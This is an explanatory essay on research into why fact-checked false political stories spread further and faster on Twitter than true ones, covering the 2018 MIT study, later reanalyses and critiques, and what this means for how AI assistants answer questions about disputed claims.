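# Why false political stories spread faster than true ones, and whether that should change how AI assistants handle contested claims

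## What counts as spreading, as false and as contested

A false political story is a factual claim about politics that people share and that fact-checkers or other named judges have rated false. Researchers compare how these stories and true ones spread on social media. In the best-known comparison, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) reported that false stories on Twitter (now X) reached more people than true ones, and reached them sooner. The difference was greatest for political stories. People now ask AI assistants about such stories. These assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, are chatbots that use language models to write replies. Whether the 2018 finding should affect those replies depends partly on what "spread", "false" and "contested" mean.

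### One rumour from its first post

On 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, a businessman named Eric Tucker photographed a line of charter buses near the centre of Austin, Texas. Later he saw news of protests against Trump in the city and connected the two. He texted a few friends, then told his 40 or so Twitter followers that the protesters were "not as organic as they seem" and had come in those buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin man says sorry for posting misleading anti-Trump protester Tweet*.

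Within hours a popular Reddit forum had picked up the story. So had Free Republic, a conservative web forum, and Trump then tweeted about professional protesters, according to Texas Public Radio (2016). On 10 November the website Gateway Pundit ran Tucker's photographs and added a claim he had not made, that somebody had paid the protesters. By Friday morning the original tweet had more than 15,000 retweets, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and the talk-show hosts Rush Limbaugh and Alex Jones had taken up the story. A New York Times count, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Case Study of a Viral Fake News Story*, put the total at 16,000 or more shares on Twitter and over 350,000 on Facebook.

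Tableau, a software company, had hired the buses to move some 13,000 conference guests around the city, and its spokeswoman confirmed this to reporters. On Friday Tucker conceded on Twitter that there was "a pretty good case" for that explanation. By five that afternoon, people had shared that tweet 18 times. He later deleted his original tweet.

Tucker's tweet contained a story, meaning a factual claim that people pass on, whether or not a news outlet published it. Vosoughi and colleagues use "news" just as broadly, to mean any claim that someone asserts on Twitter. Deciding where one story ends and another begins takes some judgement. A few days after the tweet, the website Zero Hedge published a video of parked buses in Chicago and drew the same conclusion from it. Snopes' *Anti-Trump Protesters Bused Into Austin* treats that as a similar rumour about a different city, and so as a second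 story.

A cascade is one original post and the unbroken chain of reshares that follows from it. Tucker's tweet and its retweets make up one cascade. Anyone who saw the photographs on Gateway Pundit and wrote a new tweet about them started another cascade of the same story, and the Facebook shares belong to still other cascades. If ten people each tweet a claim independently and nobody retweets them, the story has ten cascades with one user in each.

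### How to describe a cascade

A small invented example can define the measures. Ana posts a claim. Ben and Cara reshare it from her. Dan and Ella reshare it from Ben, and Finn reshares it from Cara. Gita and Hugo reshare it from Dan, and nobody reshares it after that.

The size of this cascade is the number of users in it, which is eight. (Some papers count size differently. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* counts only the retweets, which would make it seven.) Its depth is three, because the longest chain of reshares runs from Ana through Ben and Dan to Gita or Hugo. Its breadth is the largest number of users at any one step, which is also three, because Dan, Ella and Finn are all two reshares away from Ana. A cascade's speed is how long it takes to reach a given size or depth.

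Structural virality captures how far a cascade spread from person to person and not by one large broadcast. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, define it as the average distance between all pairs of users in the tree. For a tree T with n users,

ν(T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between user i and user j. Ana and Ben are one link apart. Gita and Finn are five apart, since the path between them runs up through Dan and Ben to Ana and down again through Cara. The eight users form 28 pairs, the distances add up to 70, and the average is 2.5. The same eight people could have produced quite different shapes:

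| Shape of the cascade | Size | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven reshare directly from Ana | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1.75 |
| The tree described above | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Each person reshares from the one before | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3.0 |

Depth alone is not an adequate measure of viral spread. As Goel and colleagues point out, a single long chain attached to an enormous broadcast makes the whole cascade deep, although nearly everyone in it got the content from the same source. The average distance between all pairs of people in the cascade barely changes in that case. But that average can also mislead, because two big broadcasts joined by a long, thin chain score high, and few people would call that viral.

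The reshare rate is the average number of further reshares that each share produces. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, call this "infectiousness", by analogy with disease. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, call it the branching number and divide the reshares at each step by the shares at the step before. In Ana's cascade that gives 2, 1.5, about 0.67 and then 0. Over the whole tree, eight shares produced seven reshares, a rate of 0.875. Any finished cascade of n users has an overall rate of (n − 1)/n, which depends only on its size, so researchers pool thousands of trees.

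The reshare rate, r, is the average number of further shares that each share produces. If r is below one, cascades die out. Under the simplest model, in which every share has the same prospects, their average size is then 1/(1 − r), so a rate of 0.8 gives an average of five users and 0.9 gives ten. A modest difference in people's readiness to pass a claim on can therefore double the average size of its cascades. If r is above one, some cascades keep growing until they run short of new people.

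Outsiders can seldom see the tree because Twitter, Bluesky and similar platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*. In the platform's data, Hugo would appear to have reshared straight from Ana, and her cascade would look like the first row of the table. To recover the real shape, researchers have to guess who reshared from whom, using clues such as follower numbers and the timing of posts. This problem affects measurements of a cascade's depth but not its size. For Tucker's tweet, the press reports give a fair idea of the size but no information about the depth.

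### Who decides that a story is false

In this research, a story counts as "false" when a particular fact-checker has judged it false. Vosoughi and colleagues relied on six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes. Such a verdict may reject only part of a story. In the bus story, Tucker's photographs were real and the protests did happen, but Snopes rejected the connection between them. It cited a local television station's report that the buses stood about a mile from the closest point of the rally and about half a mile from the convention centre. Snopes also noted that nobody had offered any proof of payment, a claim that Gateway Pundit, not Tucker, had made.

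Fact-checkers mostly rate claims on scales, with ratings such as "mostly false" or "half true", so researchers have to decide which ratings count as false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts 214,646 checked claims in 51 languages into false, not clear and true. It counts "misleading" and "mostly false" as false, and "half true" and "missing context" as not clear. Under this grouping, 76.3% of the claims are false, 19.4% are not clear and 4.3% are true.

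Those shares don't measure how much political talk is false, because fact-checkers choose what to check and mostly choose claims that look wrong. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an earlier count in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes'. The "true stories" in a study built on such verdicts are therefore claims that looked doubtful enough for a professional to investigate and then held up, and the study leaves out ordinary accurate reports that no one questioned.

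Fact-checkers never rule on most claims, including many prominent ones. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that researchers had logged on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, and found them for 63. The list excluded rumours with very little spread, so these figures cover only claims that people had noticed. Coverage also varied by topic, with fact-checkers addressing all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting.

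Volunteers on X also judge posts by writing Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post if enough raters find them helpful. X's rules allow only notes that call a post potentially misleading to appear there, so a volunteer who confirms a doubted post cannot show its readers a note saying so. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026, and 84.4% of them had no note of any kind. Studies that rely on verdicts exclude unchecked stories, which may be true or false.

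Researchers also use verdicts to measure readers' discernment, which is the gap between how much people believe or share true items and how much they believe or share false ones. A reader who believes everything or doubts everything has no discernment.

### Three kinds of contested claim

A contested claim is one in public dispute, and people can dispute a claim for quite different reasons.

Some claims remain contested because people reject evidence that has settled the matter, and the number of people who reject it does not make that evidence weaker. For example, many Americans still believe that fraud cost Trump the 2020 presidential election, though courts, recounts and audits found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result.

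In other cases the evidence has not come in yet. This was true of Tucker's claim on the Wednesday evening, when he was guessing from three photographs and no reporter had spoken to Tableau. By Friday the evidence had settled it. A claim can go from unsettled to settled within two days, and much of its spread may happen before then.

A third kind of dispute is about values. An example is the claim that voters should have to show photo identification. Some of the questions it raises are factual, such as how many eligible voters lack a suitable document and how often people impersonate other voters. But two people could agree on all those numbers and still disagree about how much inconvenience to honest voters is worth accepting to prevent a fraudulent vote, so a fact-checker can't rate the claim itself true or false.

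Real claims often mix these. In *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, Bourbon and Murimi (2022) sort the judgements people make about information into five groups (fact, interpretation, ideology, value and scientific legitimacy) and warn that each may involve the others. In their example, whether the United States is in decline depends on how one measures decline, and the answer often expresses ideology. They also note that an unaltered photograph can suggest something misleading, as happened with the Austin buses.

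Studies of spread that rely on fact-checkers' verdicts almost entirely cover claims that the fact-checkers thought evidence could settle, so they provide little evidence about disputes over values.

### A feed and an assistant

Software ranks the posts in a social media feed, and readers decide in public whether to pass them on. *How online misinformation works* (2025) argues that reposting brings many of the benefits of making a statement with less risk to the reposter's reputation, because the reposter can always deny having meant it. That lower risk may also make a repost less persuasive than a direct statement. Responsibility for checking facts also weakens as a post is passed along. Tucker told the Austin American-Statesman that when someone linked to Alex Jones's show retweeted him, he "kind of assumed" Jones would check the facts.

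An AI assistant writes its own answer instead of sharing someone else's post, usually in private and for the one person who asked. That person sees no share count and no replies from people with first-hand knowledge. But the same model also answers everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers all its mainline, general-access models, so changing how Claude should treat a disputed claim affects every user of those models who raises it. Two people may get somewhat different replies because wording and search results vary, but a consistent mistake will still reach a very large number of users.

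An assistant giving many users the same answer resembles a broadcast, a cascade with one source, many recipients and a depth of one. If a million people asked about the Austin buses and a model wrongly confirmed the story each time, they would all receive a false claim without anyone resharing it. Any of them could then start an ordinary cascade by pasting the answer into a post.

Grok blurs the contrast because it answers in public. Users of X tag it beneath a post, often asking "is this true?", and its answer appears in the thread. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They also cite work which found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, so even a public answer may have few readers besides the person who asked.

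### What an assistant can do with a claim

Suppose a user asks whether the Austin protesters came on hired buses. The assistant could amplify the claim, which means stating it or passing it on in a way that helps more people see or believe it. Answering "yes" would do that, and so would drafting a persuasive post for the user to publish. An assistant can amplify true claims as well as false ones. It could also hedge by saying the claim is uncertain or by presenting competing accounts, for example that some people said the buses carried protesters and others said they served a conference. It could correct the claim by saying that it is false and giving the evidence, which here is Tableau's confirmation that the buses were for its conference. Or it could refuse to discuss the subject or to write text that asserts the claim.

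One reply can combine several of these. For example, an assistant might refuse to write the post but explain where the buses came from. A correction also has to mention the claim, so some readers will first hear the claim from the correction.

The 2018 difference concerns how people behave when they can reshare a story. It could give an assistant a reason to choose one of these options over another if fast spread were itself evidence that a claim is false, or if a wrong answer about a fast-spreading claim did more damage than a wrong answer about a slow one. If neither is true, the assistant should base its answer on the evidence for the particular claim, however far that claim has spread.

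## How the difference was measured on Twitter, and what a reanalysis changed

For the 2018 study, Vosoughi and colleagues started from fact-checkers' verdicts, looked for people who had posted them in reply to a tweet, and traced everyone who had retweeted that tweet. Twitter helped fund the research and gave the three researchers, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), access to its full archive.

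### From a verdict to a cascade

The six fact-checking sites were Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, TruthOrFiction, Hoax-Slayer and the urban-legends pages of About.com. Each had its own ratings, so the researchers converted them to one scale from 1 (false) to 5 (true), then counted 1 and 2 as false, 3 as mixed, and 4 and 5 as true. Where two sites had investigated the same story, their verdicts matched 95% to 98% of the time. No story got "true" from one site and "false" from another. The sites disagreed only about whether a mostly true or mostly false story was mixed.

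Next the researchers searched for English-language tweets from September 2006 to December 2016 that linked to one of these sites. They found about 500,000 and kept those that replied directly to an original tweet. A single reply linking to Snopes would have been enough to lead them to Eric Tucker's tweet about the Austin buses. Because a reply might link to an irrelevant fact-check, they used software to score how closely the original tweet's wording matched the fact-check's headline. They discarded tweets that scored below 0.5, inspected those between 0.5 and 0.9 by hand, and accepted those above 0.9. Of the roughly 158,000 cascades checked this way, 10,331 failed. The researchers also excluded original tweets that themselves linked to a fact-check, because they wanted to study claims that were still in doubt.

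Most people who tweet a false claim never get a reply with a link to Snopes, so to find a story's other cascades, the authors searched the archive for original tweets with the same pictures, links or text as the ones they had already found. They also collected the retweets of those tweets, then removed accounts that looked automated.

The data covered about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people had tweeted more than 4.5 million times. The cascades came from only 2,448 stories (1,699 false, 490 true and 259 mixed), although the paper's abstract calls the cascades themselves "stories". They date from October 2008 to December 2016, though the period is usually given as 2006 to 2017. Because fact-checkers had picked all of these stories, the authors also tested a second sample that none of the six fact-checking sites had examined.

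"The Spread of True and False News Online" counts retweets but not replies or quote tweets, because someone who adds a comment may be disagreeing. In the paper, a story "reached" 1,500 people if that many people posted or retweeted it. The data don't show how many people read it.

### How far apart true and false stories were

In Vosoughi and colleagues' supplementary counts, 61% of false cascades and 75% of true ones consisted of a single tweet that nobody retweeted. Their main statistical test measures the widest gap between two distributions. For size, depth and breadth, that gap is about 13 percentage points, and it occurs between no retweets and at least one.

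Among the few cascades that spread widely, false ones grew much larger than true ones. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. The 100,000 figure is a loose upper bound, since the largest false cascade had 46,895 users and the largest true one had 1,649. The deepest false cascade ran to 24 successive reshares. According to the main text, no true cascade went deeper than 10, but the supplement lists one of 12.

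These very large cascades raise the averages. Dividing the number of users by the number of cascades gives about 43 users per false cascade and 8 per true one. False and true stories had almost the same number of cascades each, about 49 and 50, but an average false story drew about 2,100 participants and an average true story about 400, counting a person once for every cascade they joined. The lead of false stories therefore came from retweets, not from more people posting them independently.

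False stories also spread faster. True ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. These are probably the study's most quoted numbers, but they are among its weaker ones. No true cascade had more than 1,649 users, so the only true cascades that can count towards the first figure are those that ended with between 1,500 and 1,649 users, and there cannot have been many.

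Politics was the largest topic, with about 44,000 cascades, and political stories spread most. False political stories reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false stories reached 10,000. The supplement's counts allow a fuller comparison:

| Cascades | Number | Share with at least one retweet | Largest, in users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, political | 27,600 | 63% | 46,895 |
| True, political | 9,520 | 37% | 1,649 |
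| False, other topics | 55,005 | 26% | 35,016 |
| True, other topics | 14,889 | 18% | 1,647 |

The gap between false and true stories is 26 percentage points in politics and 9 on other topics, which supports the claim that the difference was greatest for political stories. Topic also mattered, since a true political tweet was more likely to get a retweet than a false tweet about something else. Among false stories, those about terrorism and war came closest to politics.

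The political comparison is also less certain than the number of tweets suggests. Cascades of the same story tend to reach similar sizes, so 9,520 true political cascades provide much less information than 9,520 unrelated ones would. The analysis allowed for this by grouping cascades by story when calculating standard errors, which measure how much an average might vary by chance. It also used the logarithms of cascade sizes so that a few very large cascades would not dominate the averages. On that scale, the average size of political cascades was 0.540 for false stories and 0.292 for true ones, with standard errors of 0.039 and 0.130. The difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about two. For all topics together, it is about 2.4 times. The overall difference in size is therefore fairly secure, but its exact extent in politics depends on a modest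 number of true political stories.

### Popular accounts and bots do not explain it

Vosoughi and colleagues found that, compared with users who spread true stories, those who spread false ones had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less, had joined Twitter more recently and were less often "verified", meaning that Twitter had confirmed who they were. These differences were mostly slight, but all of them should have helped true stories spread. Because a retweet by someone with few followers appears in few feeds, the gap between false and true stories could also be smaller in readers than in retweeters.

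A small number of accounts started a lot of cascades. One account started 4,717 false cascades, about 6% of all false cascades, and the ten accounts that started the most false cascades were responsible for 12%. The ten accounts that started the most true cascades were responsible for 9% of those, so the concentration was not limited to false stories.

The authors fitted a logistic regression to separate the effect of the story from that of the account that first tweeted it. This statistical model estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an event, in this case a retweet. The factors were whether the story was false and the account's age, activity, number of followers, number of accounts followed and verification status. The authors reported that, with these account characteristics held constant, a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

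The 70% figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.71, and odds are not the same as probabilities. If a true tweet had a 1% chance of being retweeted, a false tweet's chance would be about 1.7%, which is 70% more. But if the true tweet's chance were 20%, the false tweet's would be about 30%, which is only 50% more. The supplement also describes the comparison group as "true or mixed" stories, not true ones alone. Having a verified account mattered considerably more than falsity did, with an odds ratio of 4.16.

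In 2018, bots were the other obvious explanation for the difference. The main results exclude the 13.2% of accounts that a detection program scored at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Bots made up 14% of the accounts sharing false stories and 10% of those sharing true ones. When the researchers included the bots, true and false cascades grew by similar proportions, and the false ones were still larger. False cascades also remained larger when the researchers removed every cascade that a bot had started, and when they used a second detection program. They concluded that people, not bots, were responsible for the difference.

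The result looks weaker under stricter bot filtering. At a cut-off of 0.4 the program labels 27% of accounts as bots, and at 0.3 it labels 54%. False cascades were still larger on average at both settings, and the authors say that their findings do not depend on the program's sensitivity. But the gap in average size, measured in logarithms, fell by about 70% at 0.4 and by more than 80% at 0.3. The size of the difference, though not its direction, therefore depends on which accounts are counted. This doesn't prove that bots caused the gap, because a filter that rejects half of all accounts must be rejecting many people.

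### Comparing cascades of the same size

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander showed in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* that the four findings in "farther, faster, deeper and more broadly" are close to being one. A cascade of three people cannot be ten reshares deep or have a thousand people at one step. Larger cascades have more room to be deep and broad, and the average distance between their members tends to be greater too. If false cascades are larger, they will probably also score higher on the other measures, even if they differ in no other way.

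To test this, Juul and Ugander selected true and false cascades from the 2018 data so that the cascades in both groups had exactly the same sizes, matching a true cascade of 100 users, for example, with a false one of 100 users. When they compared the shapes again, the differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost disappeared. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), nobody could tell a true story from a false one by their cascade patterns if each had reached 100 people.

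The 2018 supplement already contained a hint of this. Among cascades with at least one retweet, the average structural virality (again in logarithms) was 0.188 for false cascades and 0.164 for true ones, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error.

Differences between types of content can remain after matching on size, as they did when Juul and Ugander applied the same method to the Twitter data that Goel and colleagues had used to compare news, videos, pictures and petitions. Goel and colleagues had found that petitions spread in deeper, more person-to-person cascades than other content, and size does not account for that. By contrast, as far as the data show, false and true news spread in nearly the same pattern once their cascades are matched on size.

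However, the comparison leaves out the largest false cascades. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so a false cascade of 5,000 or 40,000 has no true cascade of the same size to be matched with. The finding that the shapes match is therefore direct evidence only about small and medium cascades, while the largest ones contain a large part of all the people who shared false stories.

The difference in speed is harder to settle than the difference in shape. Juul's lecture slides, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, list "broader" and "deeper" as things to expect of larger cascades, then add "faster" with a question mark. Larger cascades might be faster because one that will end with 20,000 users passes 1,500 early, while it is still growing quickly, whereas one that will end with 1,600 reaches 1,500 near its end, when new retweets may be arriving slowly. Some of the sixfold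 difference in time may therefore come from comparing the early stage of some cascades with the late stage of others.

The reanalysis also matters for what platforms could do about false stories. Ugander told Stanford News that a platform would slow true and false news equally if it showed posts from accounts with huge followings to fewer people, or attached a warning to any post that had been passed along many times in a chain. These measures could have targeted false stories if those stories had depended on a few such accounts or travelled in unusually long chains. Ugander and Juul instead recommend making people less ready to pass on false stories.

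### Why a higher reshare rate changes the size and not the shape

After matching, a difference in the reshare rate remains. A very small model shows how this difference could make cascades much larger without altering their shape.

Suppose that every share, at each moment, either gains one more reshare, with probability p, or stops attracting them for good, with probability 1 − p. Now consider cascades of exactly three people. Ben might reshare from Ana and Cara from Ben, which makes a chain. Or Ben and Cara might both reshare from Ana, which makes a small broadcast. In the chain, Ana's post gains one reshare and stops, Ben's gains one and stops, and Cara's stops. In the broadcast, Ana's post gains two and stops, and Ben's and Cara's each stop at once. Both need two gains and three stops, so each has the probability

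p² × (1 − p)³

A three-person cascade is equally likely to be a chain or a broadcast, whatever p is. A more shareable story has a higher p, so its cascades grow large more often, but its three-person cascades still split evenly between the two shapes, as a dull story's do. The same reasoning works for cascades of any size, because a cascade of n users always takes n − 1 gains and n stops.

Juul gives a version of this argument for a standard model of epidemics, in which infected people pass on a disease until they recover. He and Ugander also checked it by simulation, generating sets of 30,000 cascades from two models, with two reshare rates for each model. After they matched the cascades by size, the sets differed in shape only when they came from different models. The result for true and false news is therefore what one would expect if both kinds of story spread by the same mechanism and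 people were just more likely to share the false ones. It doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, since two different mechanisms could happen to produce similar shapes.

A higher reshare rate can make cascades much larger. One post leads on average to R reshares, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the mean cascade size is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals the previous section's 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. Raising R by 70%, from 0.5 to 0.85, more than triples the mean size, from 2 users to 6.7.

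The number of very large cascades grows even faster. In the model with gains and stops, R equals p / (1 − p), which lets us calculate how common each size is. Cascades of exactly ten users make up about 0.4% of the total when R is 0.5 and 0.9% when R is 0.85. Cascades of exactly 50 users are nearly 190 times as common at the higher R. The Twitter data roughly match this pattern. Most cascades were tiny, whether true or false, and almost all of the very big ones were false.

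These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The 70% in the 2018 study comes from a logistic regression on the odds of a retweet and does not measure R, the average number of reshares each share produced. The result also depends heavily on the starting value of R. Raising R by 70% from 0.3 gives 0.51 and makes the average cascade only 43% larger. Raising it by 70% from 0.6 gives 1.02, where the formula for average cascade size no longer applies.

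The overall reshare rates can be calculated directly from the supplement's totals. False cascades averaged 43 users and true ones 8, which correspond to about 0.98 and 0.88 reshares per share. The rate for false stories was therefore about 11% higher, but their average cascade was about five times as large.

The simple model does not fit Twitter well. At rates of 0.98 and 0.88, it would leave 51% of false posts and 53% of true ones without any retweets, but the actual shares were 61% and 75%. Real retweeting is more uneven than the model allows. Most posts get no retweets and a few get a great many, which a single average rate does not show.

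### The mistaken report of a refutation

In March 2022 several people publicly misreported the reanalysis. Lapointe's *Does False News Travel Faster?* reports that an article of 23 March about the study of disinformation cited Juul and Ugander as having refuted the 2018 paper. When asked, both researchers denied having refuted it, and the article's author published a correction on 24 March. The same day Daniel Engber, a journalist at The Atlantic, tweeted the same false claim. He apologised two days later in an article for the magazine, *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*.

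Engber noted that by then about 5,000 academic papers had cited the 2018 study and more than 500 news outlets had mentioned it, so a refutation would have been big news.

Juul and Ugander found that the differences between true and false cascades nearly vanish when cascades of equal size are compared. But true and false cascades differ in size, so this comparison does not undermine the finding that false stories reached more people. Similarly, finding that men and women of the same height have equally long arms would not show that men and women are equally tall on average. Lapointe describes the remaining disagreement as largely semantic, since the original and reanalysis teams differ over whether to count "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" as four results or as four aspects of one.

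Someone who believes that false stories spread in a characteristic shape might build a detector that looks for long chains of retweets. If Juul and Ugander are right, it would mostly find large cascades, including some of true stories.

### Nobody recorded who reshared from whom

Twitter credits every retweet to the original post, so the 2018 study had to infer who retweeted from whom within each cascade. It used a method from Goel and colleagues that relies on the timing of retweets and on who follows whom.

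In the invented cascade from the previous section, Ana's claim reached Hugo through Ben and then Dan. If Hugo follows Dan but not Ana or Ben, and retweeted after Dan did, the method described in Vosoughi and colleagues' supplement correctly links him to Dan. If Hugo also follows Ana, the method links him directly to her, even if he noticed the post through Dan's retweet. If he follows none of them and found the post through a search, the method has no follower relationship to use. The researchers also had to estimate who followed whom at the time of each retweet, using the order of the follower lists and the dates people joined Twitter.

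DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, tested how much these choices matter. They started with the 2018 data and dropped the cascades that had no retweets and some that lacked follower counts, which left 40,839. The link is certain in a cascade with only two users, but 28,062 had three or more and required guesswork. For these, they gave every earlier sharer a probability of being a retweeter's parent, rather than picking one parent by a fixed rule. The probability was higher for people who had many followers and for people who had shared recently. They tried nine ways of weighting these two factors and built 100 versions of each cascade for every weighting.

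For cascades of more than about 100 users, a rebuilt tree and the original 2018 tree shared, on average, less than a fifth of the links that appeared in either. Trees rebuilt under the same weighting differed similarly from one another. Giving more weight to recent sharers also made cascades deeper, narrower and higher in structural virality. The distributions of depth, breadth and structural virality differed significantly between methods in 122 of 135 comparisons.

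No one can say which version is right, because there is no record of the true paths to check them against. DeVerna and colleagues say explicitly that their own method is not more accurate than the older one. Better data would only partly help. Facebook's researchers could see which reshares a user clicked on, but when someone clicked on several, they still could not tell which one had prompted that person to reshare. The assumption that people reshare only from accounts they follow has also become less realistic, since half or more of X's main recommended feed now comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. It was probably safer for most of the tweets in the 2018 data.

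DeVerna and colleagues compared methods of reconstructing cascades but did not test whether false cascades remain deeper than true ones under each method. False cascades may well remain deeper, because Vosoughi and colleagues used one method throughout and its errors affect both kinds of story. But the errors are worse in large cascades, which were mostly false, so a figure such as "20 times as long to reach a depth of 10" depends on the method in a way that the figures for size do not. Juul and Ugander used the same reconstructed trees, so their finding that the shapes match has the same weakness.

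## Whether the difference holds in other samples, and what speed says about a single story

The 2018 result describes claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, as critics pointed out almost at once. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Does fake news spread faster on Twitter?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that the data cover only "rumor cascades" and so can't show how much of all news is false. He added that most people are convinced that 2 + 2 = 4, but probably not because they heard it through a rumor cascade.

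### The true news that nobody checks

The philosopher Maarten Boudry made the same objection. News that Emmanuel Macron had won the French presidency, that an earthquake had struck the Caribbean, or that Daniel Craig would play James Bond again reaches millions of people, sometimes within minutes, and no fact-checker investigates it because nobody doubts it. Fact-checkers also skip claims so obviously false that hardly anyone believes them, which leaves doubtful claims already in wide circulation. Boudry prefers the researcher Alberto Acerbi's narrower reading of the study, that rumours fact-checkers later debunked did better than rumours they later confirmed.

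Most of the press coverage dropped that qualification. In Poynter (2018), Alexios Mantzarlis collected headlines such as "False news travels 6 times faster on Twitter than truthful news". He suggested replacing "true news" with the clumsier "fact-checked news found to be true". He also reported that Sinan Aral, who co-wrote the study, had confirmed on Twitter that the sample did not cover all real and false news.

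In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) reused the 2018 data and counted 82,605 false cascades and 24,409 true ones. The remaining cascades from the 2,448 stories had mixed verdicts. Excluding those, 77% of the cascades were false. Like other counts of fact-checkers' verdicts, that figure would greatly overestimate the share of all tweets that are false.

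The way fact-checkers choose claims could also distort the gap between false and true stories. Suppose they check a false claim only once it is popular, because debunking an obscure one would publicise it, but check a true claim whenever a puzzled reader asks about it. The false stories in the sample would then have spread more widely than the true ones, even if false and true claims generally spread equally well. The opposite bias could arise if fact-checkers notice strange but true claims only after they have spread very widely. Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone which of these happened.

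### A second sample, and a different way of counting

Vosoughi and colleagues expected this objection, so they tested a second sample of rumours that none of the six sites had investigated. They ran a rumour-detection program on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three undergraduates from MIT and Wellesley College looked up the resulting claims on the web. The students worked separately and agreed on the verdict for 90% of 13,240 cascades. Among those, false cascades were again larger, deeper and faster, and the widest gap between the size distributions of true and false cascades was again about 13 percentage points.

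This is good evidence that the editorial habits of six websites did not produce the difference. It answers Boudry less well, because a program built to find rumours would probably still miss most undisputed news. All the tweets also came from a single US presidential election year.

Measures of cascade size can also understate the spread of a story that many people post independently, as they might after hearing it on television. In the main sample, a larger share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, each started by a separate post, and this held for political stories too. If 5,000 people each post a true report and nobody retweets them, its average cascade has one user. A false story with a single cascade of 4,000 users looks far more viral, although fewer people shared it.

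In the 2018 data, counting by story doesn't reverse the result, since the average false story still drew about five times as many participants as the average true one. In other samples, it may. Vosoughi and colleagues mention in a note that Friggeri and colleagues, who studied about 4,000 rumours on Facebook in 2014, found that true rumours averaged more shares than false ones, with little difference in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues don't treat this as decisive because the sample was smaller, it missed a rise in false news after 2013, and more shares don't necessarily mean deeper, broader or faster spread.

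The point about timing is reasonable, but the one about sample size is harder to accept, because 4,000 rumours is more than the 2,448 stories in the Twitter study. Shares don't measure depth or speed, but they are close to cascade size, the measure on which the 2018 finding is most secure. The Facebook result therefore does conflict with the 2018 finding.

### Posts that Twitter users checked themselves

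A larger disagreement comes from Twitter itself. In January 2021 the company began piloting Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, which let volunteers mark any tweet as misleading or not misleading. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) used the earliest note on each of 15,256 tweets, of which volunteers had marked 14,384 as misleading and only 872 as not misleading.

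The misleading tweets averaged 1,478 retweets and the others 2,478. Part of that gap arose because the accounts that posted the misleading tweets had fewer followers. Drolsbach and Pröllochs therefore controlled for each account's follower count, age and verified status, the tweet's sentiment, and a few other factors. Misleading tweets still received 36.62% fewer retweets. The notes are very unlikely to have caused this, since almost nobody outside the pilot could see them.

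However, misleading tweets that volunteers marked as satire received about 51% more retweets than tweets marked as not misleading, and those with manipulated images or video received about 59% more. Both kinds were rare. Volunteers more often cited factual errors, missing context and unverified claims presented as fact, and each of these was associated with fewer retweets.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs point to the choice of tweets to explain the opposite results from the same platform. The accounts in the volunteers' sample had about 40 times as many followers as those in the 2018 sample, and 49% of them were verified, compared with 2%. Follower numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained after the adjustment. Another likely reason is that people seldom write a note saying that a tweet is fine. They may do so mainly when a prominent tweet is under attack, in which case the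 872 "not misleading" tweets are as unusual a group as the true stories of 2018.

The labels are also less reliable than fact-checkers' verdicts. Each came from one volunteer, and when seven paid reviewers read 300 of the tweets with their notes, their median rating matched the volunteer's 73% of the time. Drolsbach and Pröllochs's result still shows that accurate posts can spread much further than the 2018 data suggest. The largest true cascade in those data had 1,649 users, and the average "not misleading" tweet in the volunteers' sample had more retweets than that. Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not claim that the volunteers' selection is more representative than the fact-checkers'.

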